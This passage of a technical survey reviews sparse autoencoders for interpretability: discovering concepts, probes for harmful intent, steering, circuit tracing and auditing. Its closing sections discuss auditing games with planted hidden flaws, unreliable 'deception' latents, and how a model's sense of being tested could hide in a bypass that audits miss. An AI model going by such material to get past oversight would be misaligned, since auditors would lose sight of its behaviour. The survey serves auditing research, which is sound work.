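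*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In detection and steering, the user names the concept beforehand, and many other methods can act on it. When the user is still looking for the concept, an SAE supplies a long list of candidates to search.

One of their examples is earlier work led by Movva on what makes readers engage with news headlines. The method trains an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, picks the latents that predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or counting short phrases. Another example is Anthropic's study of a model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second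 line, which ends in that word.

Unreliable latents do less harm when researchers use an SAE to suggest hypotheses, because they can test the hypotheses without it. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, a researcher can check this by labeling the headlines directly. Someone relying on a detector built on the same latent would miss any protest headlines that the latent missed.

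A sparse-only search still misses any concept that has no latent, and people may dismiss a dense latent because its strongest examples look unrelated. Dismissing dense latents probably matters little for headlines, but more for understanding what a language model computes at each token.

Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler tools than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. In another dataset, they used a latent to find ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. They also reached both findings with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE's main advantage was convenience, because its latents already had descriptions.

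### Detecting a known concept

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, so it can use dense directions, sparse directions and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE probe uses only the values of a few chosen latents. Some researchers expected this restriction to help, since a probe limited to meaningful concepts might ignore accidental patterns in its training data.

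Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in the March 2025 post that proposed the frequency penalty. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Others turned a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They tested generalisation on another 3,850 prompts with different source datasets, jailbreaks and harmless instructions.

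The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and about 0.999 on the new kind. The best single SAE latent did worse on both. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on the original kind but transferred less well to the new kind, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions did 0.002 worse than one trained on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 worse on the new data. Dense latents are a less likely cause, because the reconstruction includes their signal.

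The comparison also leaves out one benefit of the SAE. The team learned from a latent for question marks that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed such differences before training either kind of probe. Even so, the team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and similar ones elsewhere.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their main experiments also used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of classifier improves performance when the best method for each task is chosen on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average benefit with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced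 classes, or with up to half the labels wrong.

They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it was a detector for the English phrase.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, taking each latent's maximum across all tokens raised the share to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information across tokens, using a learned attention step.

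### What a probing test can show about a decomposition

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE has found a complete decomposition or clear concepts. He argued that even a perfect set of human-understandable latents might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. He considers it fairer to let a person choose which latents the probe may use, based on their meanings.

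Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this by having a language model rank latents by relevance and then removing the least relevant. In two of three tasks, AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. A DeepMind researcher also replied to Marks that harmful intent is a task people care about, so the gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

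*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs and linear probes on artificial activations with known features. The probes detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE scored about 0.88. A perfect decomposition would score 1, so the SAE's lower score in this setting reflects a failure to recover the features. But harmful intent may combine many features, in which case even a correct dictionary would have no single latent for it.

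### Later probing results

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, report a result from OpenAI that is more favourable to SAEs. On a version of GPT-4o, SAE-based probes did better than probes on raw activations at tasks such as detecting harassment and wrong answers. When extra computation was available, they preferred to ask the model about the category first and then probe its raw activations. Their baseline probes on raw activations used either the last token or each coordinate's maximum across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum works poorly on raw activations.

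The strongest counterexample is a deployed filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent, described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The company could not use customers' data for training, so it trained probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes generalized better to the real messages than activation probes did, including those with an attention step. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when partial matches counted.

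Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier work, including the larger shift between training and test data, the smaller dictionary and the need to label individual tokens. On English-only data from the training distribution, SAE probes did not beat activation probes. SAE probes can be worth trying, but a developer would still need to compare them with a linear probe on the actual task.

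Better SAEs have not clearly closed the gap to linear probes. Noroozi and colleagues' design improved probing scores on SAEBench but gave only marginal gains on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. *ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) fine-tunes an SAE with labels for the target concept to narrow this gap. That may produce a better detector, but it gives up the SAE's advantage of needing no labels.

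Linear probes can also fail on new combinations of the concepts they were trained on. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that this can happen when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the paper's toy example, SAEs failed too, even with full supervision, while a sparse-coding search recovered all the concepts. This suggests that the SAE's one-pass encoder sometimes causes the failure, although a better search removed little of the error in Gemma Scope's SAEs.

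### Supposed reasoning features

Researchers often choose latents by comparing two sets of texts and keeping those whose activity differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether latents chosen this way indicate reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026). They compared written-out reasoning with general web text and took the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Their main models were Gemma 3 4B and 12B and a version of Llama trained to reason.

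They first took a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent and inserted them into texts that contained no reasoning. In each combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became measurably more active. These figures include small effects and use whichever of several insertion methods worked best. In the main models, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

For latents that did not respond, a language model generated a hypothesis about what each one detected. As counterexamples, it tried to write texts without reasoning that activated the latent strongly and paraphrased reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 latents tested met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

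This is a demanding test, since a determined search can find errors in most detectors. Running it on latents with well-established meanings, such as one for French text, would show how often a sound feature passes. The study is stronger evidence that the labels are untrustworthy than that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that such information could be spread over many latents.

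They also offer an explanation based on sparsity. Suppose reasoning text produces the activation

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. With perpendicular dictionary directions and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute values, the best code shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller ones to zero.

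If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8 however many directions the variation covers, so the code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. If the variation covers four directions, its coefficient along each is typically about 0.5 in size, and the code keeps about half of the variation's squared length. If it covers 100 directions, each coefficient is typically about 0.1 in size, and the code keeps only about 1%.

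A small bypass would not solve this problem, because it can carry a few strong directions but this variation consists of many weak ones, much like the dense term that Engels and colleagues defined. A linear probe might not do better. In the model above, $g$ averages to zero, so a linear probe trained to recognise reasoning would also rely on the cue. Detecting the variation would take a nonlinear method, such as measuring its total size.

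### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, usually by adding a direction. Peng, Movva and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and fine-tuning were both better than SAE latents at making responses include a chosen concept. They also cite evidence that SAE steering improves when researchers choose latents more carefully.

Considering only sparse latents can lead to the wrong choice. Delisle and Tan selected five latents from the 50 with the largest ablation effects and tried to use them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. To count as a success, the preference also had to stay the same when a different noun changed. With standard SAEs and rankings, the method never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With a rank-one bypass, the success rate rose to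 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 64% to 65% with or without the bypass, so the bypass mattered only where the first principal component dominated.

Strong edits can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to the latent's label. Ma and colleagues added the directions of three supposed reasoning features to Gemma 3 12B at twice their maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a science exam, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, though they describe the changes as minimal. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests the edits disrupted the answers generally.

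It would be sensible to measure how much of a latent's direction lies in the bypass's subspace before steering with the latent, and then to repeat the edit without that part. If the effect disappears, it came from changing the dense signal. This test is an inference from the ablation results, not an established procedure.

### Tracing circuits

Circuit researchers already have a way to represent what an SAE misses. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga explains that they add an error node to the graph, containing the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. If the latents describe a computation well, the error node should have little influence on the result. A bypass could have a node of its own, since the activation is an exact sum:

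$$x = BAx + \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e$$

Here $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the value and direction of latent $i$, and $e$ is the remaining error. Multiplying each term by the gradient of a later quantity estimates the term's effect on that quantity. Suppose the bypass contributes 3.0 to the gap between two logits, the latents 1.5 and the error 0.5. A graph of latents alone would then explain 30% of the total, however clear its labels were.

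The dense part can also work together with sparse parts, as in the attention mechanism that Braun and colleagues traced through the weights. Some dense signals act mainly by changing the scale in RMSNorm, so a graph that holds this scale fixed would miss this effect even if it includes a bypass node.

Selecting latents by ablation damage is also risky, because the top-ranked latents can be unstable pieces of the first principal component. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding latents with more than 1% of their squared length along that component. This removed at most 4% of working latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across training seeds. A graph built from the remaining latents still needs a node for the component.

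### Auditing for hidden behaviour

An auditor looks for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend or disclose. Researchers can practise with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Marks reports that in one such game, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Only auditors with access to the data can use this method.

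Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He sees more value in supervising a model's internal processing when no dataset isolates the unwanted part. His example is removing SAE latents for gender from a profession classifier, which requires no texts labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words also worked well in that test, so the example is weak evidence that SAEs are needed.

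Ma and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here too, because a latent labelled "deception" might respond only to common ways of writing about deception. If so, its failure to activate would be weak evidence about the model's intentions. An auditor should test the latent on paraphrases and on harmless text with the same wording.

### A workflow for using both parts

The following procedure combines methods from several studies. No published study appears to have carried out the whole sequence.

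1. Plot the density of every latent, and check whether training penalised frequent ones, since a penalty can hide dense directions. Researchers have tested this step on many SAEs.
2. Fit bypasses of several ranks, with controls for extra capacity. Delisle and Tan tested rank one, and Deng and colleagues report results for rank 24. Comparing a range of ranks in one setup is inference.
3. Ablate the bypass and the sparse part separately, with averages for each position and random changes of the same size as controls. Researchers have tested these controls on other components, but their use on a rank-24 bypass is inference.
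4. Probe the bypass for known signals, such as position, content words, the next token's first letter and the topic. Give the probe all the bypass's numbers together, because they have no individual meaning, and compare it with a probe on a random subspace of the same size. Sun and colleagues tested several of these signals in dense latents, and Deng and colleagues tested topic by removing their component. Applying the full set to a bypass is inference.
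5. Show the bypass as a node in circuit graphs, separate from the error. Error nodes are a tested precedent, but the bypass node is inference.
6. Report how much of the prediction loss each part accounts for. Experiments have measured the damage from removing single parts, but dividing the loss between them is inference.

The last step needs care because the parts interact. Suppose the model's loss is 9.0 nats with both parts replaced by their averages, 8.0 with only the bypass restored, 6.0 with only the sparse part restored, and 2.7 with both restored. Restoring the bypass lowers the loss by 1.0 nats if it is restored first and 3.3 if it is restored second. For the sparse part, the reductions are 3.0 and 5.3. It is best to report both figures for each part, or their averages of 2.15 and 4.15 nats, which add up to the full improvement of 6.3. If the unedited model's loss is 2.5 nats, the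 remaining 0.2 comes from the reconstruction error.

The report should also give the reconstruction error outside the bypass. In Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the share of variance left unexplained outside the first principal component was typically about 99 times the overall share. The two shares were nearly equal once the researchers excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

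### What an unexplained bypass can hide

An auditor who examines only the latents misses the signals that the bypass carries, and some hidden behaviours could plausibly depend on those signals. For example, a model might track whether a conversation looks like a test. That estimate would have a value at every token and need only one direction, so a bypass could absorb it if its value varied enough. No experiment has found a signal of this kind in a bypass, but a search of the dictionary would not reveal one.

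Adding the bypass could make the audit look more convincing, because the dictionary would have fewer puzzling dense latents and its labels might be clearer. But the least understood content would have moved into the bypass. Ablating the whole bypass would not reliably show whether it carries the suspected property, because the damage to the model's predictions could hide a change in one specific behaviour. The auditor would need to compare conversations that differ only in that property, find the direction in the bypass that separates them, and change only that direction. Without this test, a finding of "no suspicious latents" applies only to the sparse part of the model's activations.
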